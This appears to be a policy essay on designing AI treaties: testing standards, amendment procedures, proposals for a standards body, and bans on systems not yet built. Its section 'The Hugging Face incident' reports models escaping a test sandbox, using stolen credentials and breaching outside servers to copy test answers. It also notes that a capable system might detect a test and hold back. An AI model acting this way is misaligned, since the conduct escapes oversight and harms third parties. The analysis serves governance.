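The landmine approach, a treaty among willing states, would probably work less well for autonomous weapons. Mines were useful to armies but rarely decisive, while several major powers expect autonomy to be central to future wars. The shame attached to mines also depended on people being able to recognise one. After a drone strike, witnesses usually can't tell whether a pilot or a program chose the target, so a government outside the treaty could deny using autonomous weapons with little damage to its reputation. Still, such a treaty would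 stop its members' armies and companies from building the worst systems, and would give courts and campaigners a definite standard to cite.

Several governments that want rules are unwilling to move the talks to another forum. South Africa's delegate, who asked for a negotiating mandate, warned on 8 September that doing so could deepen divisions. South Korea's delegate wanted all the major states in one process.

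Panama's delegate suggested looking at Article 8, which would keep the talks inside the CCW. It lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol at any time. In August, 66 of the 128 parties had already said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). If they all supported such a request, the conference would have to take place. But Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol the same way they adopted the original convention in 1980, by consensus, so one government could still prevent its adoption.

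## How would a treaty set common technical standards?

The experts in Geneva argued over "shall" and "should", but even a rule that uses "shall" doesn't settle how to check whether a developer has obeyed it. A treaty might forbid companies from releasing a model that gives serious help to people making biological weapons. A developer in California and one in Beijing could then test similar models by different methods, and each could honestly report that its model had passed. To compare the results, governments would need a technical standard, which is an agreed specification of how to build, test, measure or report something.

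### What a standard would contain

Testers could use a randomized trial to measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. They would recruit science graduates with no laboratory training and randomly assign them to two groups. One group would use the model without the safeguards that normally make it refuse dangerous questions, while the other would have only an internet search engine. Everyone would write a plan for a laboratory task that involves a harmless microbe but requires some of the same skills as making a biological weapon. Specialists would then grade the plans without knowing who had used the model. The difference between the two groups' success rates would measure how much the model helped.

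Small choices in how a test is run can change its result. Suppose that 10% of people succeed at a task with a search engine and 20% succeed with the model. In a trial with 20 people per group, about two people would succeed in the first group and four in the second, a gap that chance often produces. Testers would need about 200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of attempts matters too. A model that answers a hard question correctly one time in ten has a probability of 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, of doing so at least once in ten attempts. A laboratory that allows ten attempts would therefore report a much higher success rate for the same model than a laboratory that allows one.

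Somebody also has to decide how large a gap is too large. Scientists can measure the gap, but setting the limit means weighing the danger against the model's uses, so governments would probably want to keep that decision for themselves.

A standard for incidents would specify which events a developer must report, to whom and how soon. Existing deadlines differ. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. California gives developers 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. From January 2027, New York will give them 72 hours. The definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline. An agent that escapes from its test environment and does no damage may not count under a rule that covers only harmful events. Aviation authorities also collect reports of near misses. According to Regroup Playbook's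 *Look to the Skies*, an essay on what AI policy could learn from civil aviation, pilots and airlines can report them without fear that a court will use the reports against them.

A third kind of standard would cover how developers protect the file that holds a model's weights, which make up most of its parameters. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed five levels of security for weights, from stopping amateurs to stopping the best-resourced state hackers. A standard could attach particular measures to each level, such as a limit on how fast data can leave the servers. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy a one-terabyte model, which would give the owner time to notice.

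### Who writes AI standards now

The main international committee on AI standards, SC 42, belongs jointly to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology, the IEC. According to ISO, the committee was created in 2017 and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. iTeh Standards' catalogue page *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* lists 45 published standards. Countries take part through their national standards bodies, which have one vote each. A standard passes if at least two thirds of participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

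The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its work on AI. An auditor can certify that a company follows it without testing whether the company's models are dangerous. BSI, the British standards body, lists an overview of benchmarking among the committee's unfinished documents, but it is a technical report, which ISO publishes to inform people and not to set requirements.

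Standards carry more legal weight in the EU. CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, write standards to support the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks whether each one accurately reflects the Act. If so, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and regulators presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Companies may prove compliance in other ways, but most will probably prefer the standard.

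CEN and CENELEC published the first of these standards, EN 18286, in July 2026. It sets requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's legislation tracker page *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

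European work on the AI standards ran late. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, blames the complexity of the task, the standards bodies' limited resources, the effort of reaching consensus in a very large committee, and legal requirements that no earlier standard had covered. EU lawmakers acknowledged in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that the delay had made the AI Act more burdensome than they expected. CEN and CENELEC had already decided in October 2025 to speed up the work by skipping the final vote on a standard if their national members approved it at an earlier stage. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the drafters will deal with any remaining comments in the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the drafting committee warned that the acceleration could undermine consensus.

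Government institutes hold much of the practical knowledge about AI's dangerous abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models, often before their release. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Trump administration's new name for the Biden-era AI Safety Institute. *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI* (Pyzyk, 2026) reports that the center has started an initiative on standards for AI agents. In November 2024, the two countries formed a network with Japan, Singapore, Kenya, the EU and four others. A year later its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The members compare methods and run joint tests but cannot bind one another. China does not belong to the network, so any exchange of test methods with the US would have to go through the two governments'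 separate talks on AI.

### Writing the test into an annex

States could make any of this work legally binding by including it in an annex to a treaty, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with its schedules of chemicals. An ordinary amendment to that convention fails if any party votes against it, and it takes effect only after every party that voted for it has ratified it. Article XV provides a faster procedure for changes to the schedules and for technical changes to most of the other annexes.

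Under this procedure, the 41-state Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If it recommends the change, the parties have another 90 days to object. If none does, the change is approved. A single objection sends the proposal to the conference of all parties, which can adopt it by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting if it fails to reach consensus. The change normally binds every party, including those that opposed it, 180 days after officials announce its approval.

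An uncontested change could therefore take about a year, but it can take longer in practice. In October 2018, governments first proposed adding the family of nerve agents used in Salisbury, and the change took effect in June 2020.

An annex on the biological test would specify the method, the number of participants and the largest permitted gap between the groups, so a government could not switch to an easier method if its national champion failed. But if new models made the test useless, the old version would remain law for about a year, or longer if one government objected.

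The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has one procedure for tightening limits on gases it already controls and another for adding new gases. Under Article 2(9), the parties can adjust existing limits by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries with special terms under the treaty and a majority of the other parties. An adjustment binds every party six months after the official notice, and no parliament has to ratify it. In 2007 the parties used this procedure to bring forward the phase-out of a group of gases called HCFCs by ten years. Adding a new gas takes a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

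If an AI treaty copied these rules, the parties could use an adjustment to cut the permitted gap in the biological test from ten percentage points to five, but they would need an amendment to add a test for cyberattacks. If the double majority treated states with large AI developers as one group and all other states as the second, neither group could impose a test on the other.

### Referring to outside standards

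A treaty can also oblige its parties to use standards that another organisation writes. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade does this for goods. Under Article 2.4, a government that regulates a product must use relevant international standards "as a basis" for its rules, unless they would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve its aim. Article 2.5 gives governments an incentive to follow these standards. A rule that does so and protects health, national security or certain other interests is presumed not to restrict trade unnecessarily, although other members can try to prove otherwise.

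Governments have lost cases over Article 2.4. In 2002, Peru won a challenge to an EU rule that reserved the name "sardines" for one species, found mainly in European waters. An international food standard let sellers use the name for related species if they added a description such as "Pacific".

Neither article has a voting rule, because the vote takes place in the standards body. If an AI treaty required developers to follow "the current edition" of an ISO test for whether AI models help with biological weapons, a two-thirds vote at ISO to revise the test would in effect change the law in every party. Governments might dislike that, particularly where company engineers make up most of the national delegation to ISO. They could keep control by naming one edition in the treaty, but then they would have to renegotiate to update it. Either approach would be slow, because ISO usually takes about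 three years to develop a standard.

The WTO agreement itself would not be enough for AI because it covers goods, and a model that customers use over the internet is probably a service. If a treaty relied on ISO standards, people might have to pay to read their legal duties, because ISO sells many of its standards. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public must have free access to standards that support EU law, because those standards are part of that law.

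### Delegating to a standing body

Governments that want quicker changes can create an organisation whose rules apply unless states refuse them. The 1944 Chicago Convention did so for civil aviation. Under Article 90, two thirds of the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, can adopt a standard. It takes effect after three months, or longer if the council chooses, unless a majority of member states disapprove. Article 38 lets a state depart from the standard if it notifies ICAO of the difference. When the council amends an existing standard, the state has 60 days to give notice.

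Article 33 makes this apparent loophole less attractive. States have to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences only if they were issued under requirements that meet ICAO's minimum standards. A government that sets lower requirements risks having its airlines turned away abroad.

Shipping has a similar system. Under Article VIII of the 1974 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, two thirds of the parties present and voting in a committee can change most of the technical rules. A change counts as accepted after a set period, normally two years and at least one, unless objections come from more than a third of the parties or from parties that together have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. It enters into force six months later for every state that has not objected. Governments introduced this rule because the 1960 convention had required two thirds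 of the parties to accept each change explicitly, and so few replied that none of the changes adopted between 1966 and 1973 took effect.

Under rules like aviation's, a council could replace the biological test within months once experts had agreed on a better one. A party that considered 200 participants per group excessive could give notice that it would use 50 instead. Other parties could then refuse to admit the models it had approved. That threat would matter to a company that sells access to its model through its own servers, but much less to a developer that publishes the weights for anyone to download.

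### Relying on peer review

A treaty could leave the standard itself non-binding and make only reviews of compliance compulsory. Banking supervisors already use such reviews extensively, although no treaty obliges them to take part. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, including the United States, China and the EU. It decides by consensus, and under its charter, its decisions have no legal force. Members promise to put its standards into national law, and the committee sends supervisors from other countries to assess whether the national rules match.

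This pressure has limits. In 2014 the reviewers graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-worst of four grades, but the EU still kept some of the provisions they had criticised, including easier terms for loans to small businesses. The committee set January 2023 as the start date for its latest reforms, but the EU didn't begin applying most of them until 2025.

For the biological test, each government would publish its own version and foreign experts would compare it with the common one. A state that tested models on only 50 people per group would have to explain why, and its developers' customers could read the criticism. The state could still leave its test unchanged. This pressure may be enough for a state that wants foreign companies to trust its models, but it would hardly restrain a government that saw testing as a disadvantage in competing with a rival.

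### Speed, force and control

The table compares what would happen to a change in the biological test under each model.

| Model | Who controls the test | How quickly a change applies | Whether a party can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons annex | All parties, and one objection forces a conference | About a year if nobody objects | No |
| Ozone adjustment | All parties, by consensus or a double majority | About a year, including six months' notice | No |
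| Reference to ISO | National standards bodies | About three years for a new standard | Only if the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate |
| Aviation standard | A council of some member states, which all the members elect | From three months after adoption | Yes, by notifying a difference |
| Shipping rule | Two thirds of the parties that vote | At least 18 months | Yes, by objecting |
| Banking review | Supervisors, by consensus | Whenever each country changes its rules | Yes, but reviewers publish the failure |

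The three-month figure for aviation is misleading on its own because ICAO's experts usually spend much longer preparing a standard. The aviation model is still quicker than the others, mainly because states accept the rules in advance and can depart from them later.

Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty can be changed fastest when few parties have to agree. In their proposal, the new agency's director-general alone could make the 30-day emergency changes to the compute thresholds, and only the United States and China would have to approve them afterwards. A similar power over the biological test would be useful if a new model turned out to help attackers in a way that testers had overlooked, but it would be harder to fit into a treaty with a hundred equal parties. The usual objection periods would not fit within thirty days, and many governments would hesitate to let one official rewrite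 their obligations.

Drafters could use different methods for different parts of the standard. The permitted gap between the groups is a political choice, so it belongs in an annex that governments vote on. The questions, the number of attempts and other details go out of date much faster, so experts could change them under a rule like the aviation one.

### Proposals for a new standards body

In 2023 the founders of OpenAI proposed an agency for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Less than a year later, Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that the search for a single institution had faded because the problems and organisations involved were too varied.

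The idea returned in 2026 in a milder form. In May, OpenAI supported a US-led body that would include China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. The report does not mention inspectors or explain how the benchmarks would become binding. Over the summer, Dario Amodei of Anthropic backed a "global standards body", and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, urged Washington to lead on shared standards, according to Regroup Playbook.

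Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, gave the most detailed plan in a *Foreign Affairs* essay on 3 December (Trager, 2026). He sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development, so he suggests a standards organisation that leaders could found within months by a declaration at a summit. It would be modelled on the international bodies for aviation and shipping, and above all on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering.

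The FATF began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a declaration by the G7, a group of rich democracies. It assesses whether countries regulate their banks properly and puts those that fail on grey or black lists. Banks often stop doing business in listed countries, because a mistake there could lead to billions in fines and the loss of access to dollar payments. By Trager's count, membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply the standards. The organisation can also act quickly, as when it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

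Trager's AI organisation would do the following:

- adopt safety standards, which could prohibit models that pose severe biological risks and require outside safety evaluations
- check whether each country had put the standards into its laws, and certify the countries that had
- ask its members to trade AI technology only with certified countries

Members could refuse to import AI services from a country that failed certification, or to sell it chips, cloud computing and manufacturing equipment. The Netherlands, for example, could withhold its lithography machines, which chip factories need. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) proposed certifying countries and restricting trade with those that aren't certified. A later essay also suggests a way to start without a treaty.

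For the biological test, Trager's organisation would check whether American law requires a suitable test before release. It could do this by reading the statutes and executive orders, without a site visit. This is cheap, but a legal requirement does not prove that anyone runs the test well. The FATF learned this too, and since 2013 its reviewers have also assessed whether national rules work in practice, by visiting the country and interviewing officials and banks. An AI organisation would probably need similar visits. Trager also proposes that companies that rent out computing power report suspicious activity.

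The system would be harder to apply if the United States or China failed the assessment. According to *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian summary of the essay, the two countries hold more than four fifths of the world's AI computing power. Trager would give them permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, without exempting them from the standards. Each could then block a standard it disliked, and perhaps its own listing. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. Trager argues that the organisation would be worthwhile even if both countries stayed out at first, because American and Chinese companies want customers in Europe, India, Japan and the Gulf. He concedes that it could not stop a secret state programme without tracking chips and inspecting sites.

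Regroup Playbook draws a different lesson from aviation and recommends keeping AI safety standards apart from disputes over export controls and access to computing power. Trager, by contrast, relies on trade restrictions to enforce the standards. At the Chicago conference in 1944, the United States wanted open competition between airlines, and Britain wanted an authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. They never really settled the question, but subcommittees agreed on common rules for weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences.

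Article 33 of the Chicago Convention lets a country refuse aircraft certified under rules weaker than the convention's minimum standards. Refusing a product that failed the standard is easier to defend than the wider sanctions Trager proposes. Blocking a country's chip supply because it lacks a required law would put more pressure on its government, but it would also punish all its AI developers, including careful ones.

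A summit could found such an organisation fairly soon. In 2027 the UK takes over the presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China. The UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to put AI at the top of the agenda, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A summit declaration would avoid the long wait for ratifications, but it would create no legal duty unless a treaty followed.

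### Is AI testing mature enough?

Some tests become obsolete almost as soon as testers finish them. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest cyberattack test, which simulates the network of a fictional company with valuable research. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in just over five hours without human help. "It was solved the first time we used it," the institute wrote, according to The Jakarta Post. The parties could not have written that test into an annex and replaced it in time, even under the aviation rule.

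Tests can go out of date as models improve, which is a good reason to keep individual tests out of the treaty, but the parties could still agree on rules for testing. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. For instance, a standard could require developers to have an outside laboratory run an unpublished test, and to retire any test that most new models pass. Auditors could check those steps however quickly the models improved.

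Immature tests are also better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a simulated network has at least that ability, but one that fails may have been prompted badly or given too few attempts. Even after the OpenAI models succeeded, AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". A treaty could therefore let a bad result in the biological test block a release, while treating a good result as a reason to proceed carefully and test again. Developers would fairly complain that they could never fully clear a model, but nobody yet has a test that could.

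### Would companies write their own rules?

Companies have the most experts and can pay them to sit through years of meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, reported in January 2025 that more than half the members of the European committee on AI standards came from companies or consultancies. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has examined the transparency of the process and the range of experts on the committee. Before the first drafts became public, people could follow the work only if they had inside access to the meetings or pieced together fragments of minutes and work programmes, according to a post on the AI Standards Hub.

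The committees also hear from consumer groups and trade unions. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). ISO's AI committee has formal links with Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation, but organisations with this status cannot vote.

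Company influence would harm some parts of the biological test more than others. Developers know best how to get good answers out of a model, so excluding them would make the test worse. But they have an interest in a high permitted gap. If governments set the limit, published the drafts and paid independent experts to attend, the companies could contribute their knowledge without choosing how much risk the public accepts.

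### Could standards disguise protectionism?

Governments openly treat AI standards as a way to win markets. The Trump administration wrote in its AI Action Plan that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" (quoted by the consultancy American Global Strategies, 2026). Nguyen argues in *Assuring Intelligence*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, that independent validation and incident reporting give a competitive advantage. A rival could reasonably suspect that a standard written in Washington, Brussels or Beijing favors the companies based there.

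A country could use the biological test to keep out foreign models without mentioning nationality, for example by requiring its own laboratories to repeat every test, charging a high fee and taking six months. The usual remedy is mutual recognition, in which parties accept each other's results if the laboratories meet a common standard. Aviation has had mutual recognition since 1944. It would be difficult between the United States and China, which might not trust each other's laboratories. A foreign laboratory that tested a model would also learn a lot about it.

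Trade law also limits how exclusive a standards club can be. In 2012 the WTO's judges refused to treat a definition of "dolphin-safe" tuna as an international standard, because new countries could join the body that wrote it only by invitation. To benefit from Article 2.5, Trager's organisation would have to let any WTO member join. Members could instead defend their trade restrictions as national security measures, but every government could then use the same defence for ordinary protectionism.

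### Would weak standards last?

Governments under pressure to agree quickly may accept a poor test and then find it hard to change. By then, companies will have spent money on meeting the rules and laboratories will have bought equipment for the test, so both may resist a stricter version. The European fast track carries some of this risk, because companies will build their systems around a first edition that leaves some comments to be addressed in the next.

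A weak international standard can also hold back countries that want a stronger one. Under Article 2.4 of the WTO agreement, a government that demands more than the international standard may have to defend its choice, as the EU did over sardines. If ISO adopted a test with 20 people per group, a country that required 200 could face a complaint from a foreign developer's government. The country should have a strong defense, since a trial with only 20 people per group would often miss a doubling of the success rate, but it would have to spend years arguing the case.

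The Montreal Protocol deals with both problems. Article 2(11) allows parties to take stricter measures than the protocol requires, and Article 6 requires them to review the controls at least every four years. Four years would be too long for AI, where AISI's hardest test was obsolete after its first use. A treaty could give each edition of the biological test an expiry date, perhaps a year after adoption. If governments failed to agree on a replacement by then, developers would have to meet the strictest national test among the parties. Companies that wanted a single, predictable rule would then have a reason to help finish the new edition on time.

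## What changes when a treaty covers AI systems that do not exist yet?

Testers can run the biological test only on a trained model. A ban on superintelligence would cover something nobody has built, so inspectors would have nothing to examine.

An existing system is a trained model, whether or not its developer has released it. Nobody has trained a hypothetical system yet, so a treaty can identify it only by its expected abilities, the inputs it would need or the methods people would use to make it. The distinction can be unclear during training. According to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), Anthropic's staff used several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, which are copies of its parameters at particular moments, while the company was still training it. The staff were using existing systems although the finished model was still hypothetical. A treaty could avoid this confusion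 by counting every usable snapshot as a system.

The table compares a treaty that bans an existing face recognition product with one that bans superintelligence.

| Point of comparison | Ban on an existing product | Ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule refers to | Software that inspectors can examine | A description that drafters write in advance |
| Evidence of harm | People whom the police arrested after a false match | Theory, forecasts and the behaviour of weaker models |
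| Who loses | The seller, and police forces that rely on the product | Companies that hope to build it, and people it might have helped |
| What triggers the rule | Somebody sells or uses the product | Somebody prepares to build the system, for instance by starting a large training run |
| What a breach looks like | A police force keeps using the product | A company takes a forbidden step, even if it never reaches superintelligence |

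Even if a ban on superintelligence worked, there would be little evidence to justify it, because nobody would see the harm it had prevented. Critics could always say there had never been a danger.

A developer could also breach the treaty by accident, by creating superintelligence without intending to, whereas a police force knows which software it uses. Scher and colleagues contrast their draft with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which seeks to contain a threat that already exists. Because nobody knows where the point of no return lies, Article I of their draft also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence.

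### Three ways to name a system nobody has built

| Named by | Example of a clause | When inspectors could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | "No party shall build AI that outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks." | After somebody has built the system | The check may come too late |
| Inputs | "No party shall allow a training run above 10^24 FLOP." | Before or during training | It catches harmless systems and misses dangerous ones that need few inputs |
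| Method | "No party shall let AI systems train their successors without human approval." | While people are doing the work | Somebody may invent a method that the clause does not describe |

A treaty clause based on what an AI system can do stays relevant however the system is built. A clause based on inputs such as computation gives inspectors something to measure, but the danger of a given amount of computation changes as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues also warn that AI built on different principles from today's might need far less computation.

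In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) asks governments to halt recursive self-improvement. He leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The rule would target a method of development that might produce superintelligence quickly. However, inspectors would have to know how a company's researchers and models divide the work, which is harder to see from outside than a building full of chips.

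Even the term "artificial intelligence" is hard to define. If a treaty covered only machine learning, researchers could look for a technique it didn't cover. Scher and colleagues therefore chose a broad definition, but they admit it may be too broad because it could cover spellcheckers.

### A definition nobody could test safely

The draft by Scher and colleagues uses all three ways of naming a system, but its central definition is based on ability, covering AI that can plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition states the danger clearly, but inspectors have no safe way to test whether a system meets it.

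The only direct test of whether a system could cause serious harm would be to let it try. Testers could use a simulation instead, but a system far more capable than they are might recognise the simulation and hold back. It might also break out, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. Tests of separate skills, such as designing a virus or breaking into a power grid, would measure only some of the system's abilities. A system that did poorly on all of them could still be dangerous, and by the time one did very well, it might be too late to act.

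The draft therefore presumes intent. Under Article II, any AI development that the treaty's agency has not authorised and that violates the limits on training "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Inspectors would have to prove only that the developer had no authorisation and had broken the limits, which they could often do from chip records without judging anyone's intentions or the finished model.

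Singapore's drug law similarly presumes that anyone carrying more than two grams of pure heroin intends to sell it, though the accused can try to prove otherwise. The draft's definition of superintelligence does not include a way to prove otherwise, although a separate article provides for settling disputes. If a company trained a model of ocean currents with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and forgot to apply for an exemption, the treaty would treat it as if it had tried to build superintelligence. A university that ran sixteen H100 chips for two weeks without reporting the run might face the same presumption, depending on whether lawyers counted the reporting rule as one of the "limits".

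Parties could respond to a violation with sanctions or stronger measures, so a false presumption could be dangerous. A fairer version would let a developer rebut it quickly by handing over the model and its training records. The presumption wouldn't help against a superintelligence that somebody built within the limits. Article I would still forbid the system, but governments might not find out in time.

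### Withheld systems

Withheld systems, which a developer has built but not released, fall between released products and systems that do not exist yet. Inspectors could examine a withheld model if they knew about it, but usually only the developer has whatever evidence of harm there may be. If a treaty banned the model, the developer would lose its investment, but the public would not yet rely on it. A rule that applies only when a model is sold would not cover withheld systems, and a breach might consist of employees using the model in an ordinary office.

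Developers often use models internally before releasing them. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, according to Pistillo. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use the most advanced future systems internally first. Internal versions can be more dangerous than public ones. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) note that companies often use versions internally that comply with any request, and may let them change code or start training runs.

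Kwon and Casper found that recent laws and bills deal poorly with AI systems that developers have not released. A 2025 US federal bill would let officials demand a developer's code and model weights, but its main penalty would apply only when a model leaves the developer's control. California and New York require large developers to assess the risks of using models internally, but some of their rules apply only when a company uses a model "extensively", a word that neither state defines. Regulators also can't request information about a model unless they know it exists.

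A treaty could solve part of this problem by requiring notice of large training runs. If a government knew that a company had finished a run in March but released nothing by June, officials would know which model to ask about.

### The Hugging Face incident

In mid-2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could break into computer systems. It had switched off the filters that stop its customers from carrying out such attacks, because it wanted to measure the models at their strongest. The test environment could reach the outside world only through a service for installing software.

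According to OpenAI (2026), the models then found a flaw in that service that its maker did not know about, and moved through OpenAI's network until they reached a machine with open internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, so they used stolen credentials and further flaws to enter its servers and copied the answers. OpenAI believes the models were fixated on solving the test.

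The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. OpenAI later found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed.

OpenAI had missed warnings. In late May, a team there noticed that models were getting out of the test environment and onto the open internet. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

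OpenAI says it never intended to release the prototype, which was the main driver of the attack. A treaty limited to released products would therefore have missed the prototype, and would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol only in the form that customers could use, with the filters on.

European law may have the same gap. The Next Web points out that the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies once a developer has placed a model on the market. According to Kwon and Casper, the incident-reporting provisions in the EU's code of practice apply throughout a model's life, but only to models the Act already covers. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal use.

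The draft by Scher and colleagues would probably have prevented the attack, because a prototype that strong almost certainly took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. But a much narrower treaty might have been enough if it had required developers to contain withheld models securely and report any escape from a test environment, even a harmless one. OpenAI would then have had to report the escapes in May. The incident is strong evidence for covering withheld systems, but weaker evidence for banning systems that don't exist.

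If such duties led companies to expect punishment for every escape, they might run fewer tests like OpenAI's, which was meant to find out how dangerous its models were. A treaty could reduce this risk by protecting developers who report escapes promptly, as aviation rules protect pilots who report near misses.

### Models that change, and models that build other models

Developers can improve a trained model by training it further on their own code, connecting it to new tools or letting several copies work together. Scher and colleagues would cap further training, but their definition of training excludes anything that does not change the model's parameters. A company could therefore make an old model far more useful by giving it better tools, and the cap would not apply.

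A treaty could require a new assessment after every important change, but somebody has to decide which changes are important. Under the EU's code of practice, the developer largely decides. Suppose a rule requires a new test whenever a change raises a model's success rate at hacking tasks by five percentage points. A company makes ten changes in two months, and each adds two points. None of them triggers a test, although the rate has risen by 20 points. The treaty could close this gap by applying the threshold to the total increase since the last full assessment, and by requiring a new assessment at least every few months.

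Existing AI that does AI research could help create systems that do not exist yet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set a goal of having "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028", as Kwon and Casper report. If such a system worked, it could look for better training methods while the staff slept. A treaty on released products would not cover it if the company never released it. A cap on computation might not stop it either, if it found methods that needed less.

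A treaty could regulate how AI is used, for example by requiring people to approve each new training run and each change to the training method. Such a rule would be easier to define than superintelligence because it applies to an existing system doing a specific job. It would still be hard to separate permitted uses from prohibited ones, because programmers already use AI to write code for AI companies. Human approval also offers little protection if a person approves hundreds of changes a day without reading them.

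### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former aide to Trump, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) reports that companies ignored a 2023 letter from the same institute asking for a six-month halt to AI training.

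The best-known critic is Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* summarises the argument that followed. Ball thought that a prohibition would fail without global coordination, and that any organisation strong enough to enforce it would have dangerous power. He objected most to the condition that developers first show that superintelligence is safe, because he did not see how the necessary research could continue. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

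Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, replied that the ban would leave ordinary AI alone, so critics who expect superintelligence to be far away should lose little from it for years. This reply works if the treaty defines superintelligence by ability, but not if drafters turn the ban into a limit on computation, as Scher and colleagues do, because that limit would stop ordinary large models immediately.

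Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the institute, compared the statement to early calls to ban child labour, which came before anyone had agreed on legal definitions of "child" and "labour". Ball answered that rules on child labour were far easier to put into practice. Tegmark's comparison is fair for an open letter, whose signatories can leave the details until later, but a treaty must define its terms before governments can ratify it.

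### Should states act before the system exists?

The argument for acting before an AI system exists has five premises: the harm could be irreversible, there may be little warning, interests become entrenched once the system exists, states can agree more easily when they don't know who would win the race to build it, and drafters can already write the rule.

#### Irreversible harm

A government that bans a dangerous product too late can still recall it and compensate the victims, but nobody could do that after human extinction or after an AI system had permanently taken control from people.

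The main objection is that the evidence of future danger is weak. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that experts tend to overestimate dangers from their own field, and that forecasts more than ten years ahead are almost useless for policy. In Shapira's podcast debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball said that nobody had persuasively explained how AI would cause extinction. Delaying AI can also do permanent harm, because people may die waiting for a medicine that better AI would have discovered.

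If waiting another year adds a 1% chance that somebody builds superintelligence, and superintelligence would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, the expected loss from waiting is 8 million of the roughly 8 billion people alive. If the chance of killing everyone is instead one in ten thousand, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, and a year's delay to medical research could easily cause more deaths. The harm could be irreversible in both cases, so that premise alone isn't enough to determine how much governments should give up to avoid it.

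#### Short warning

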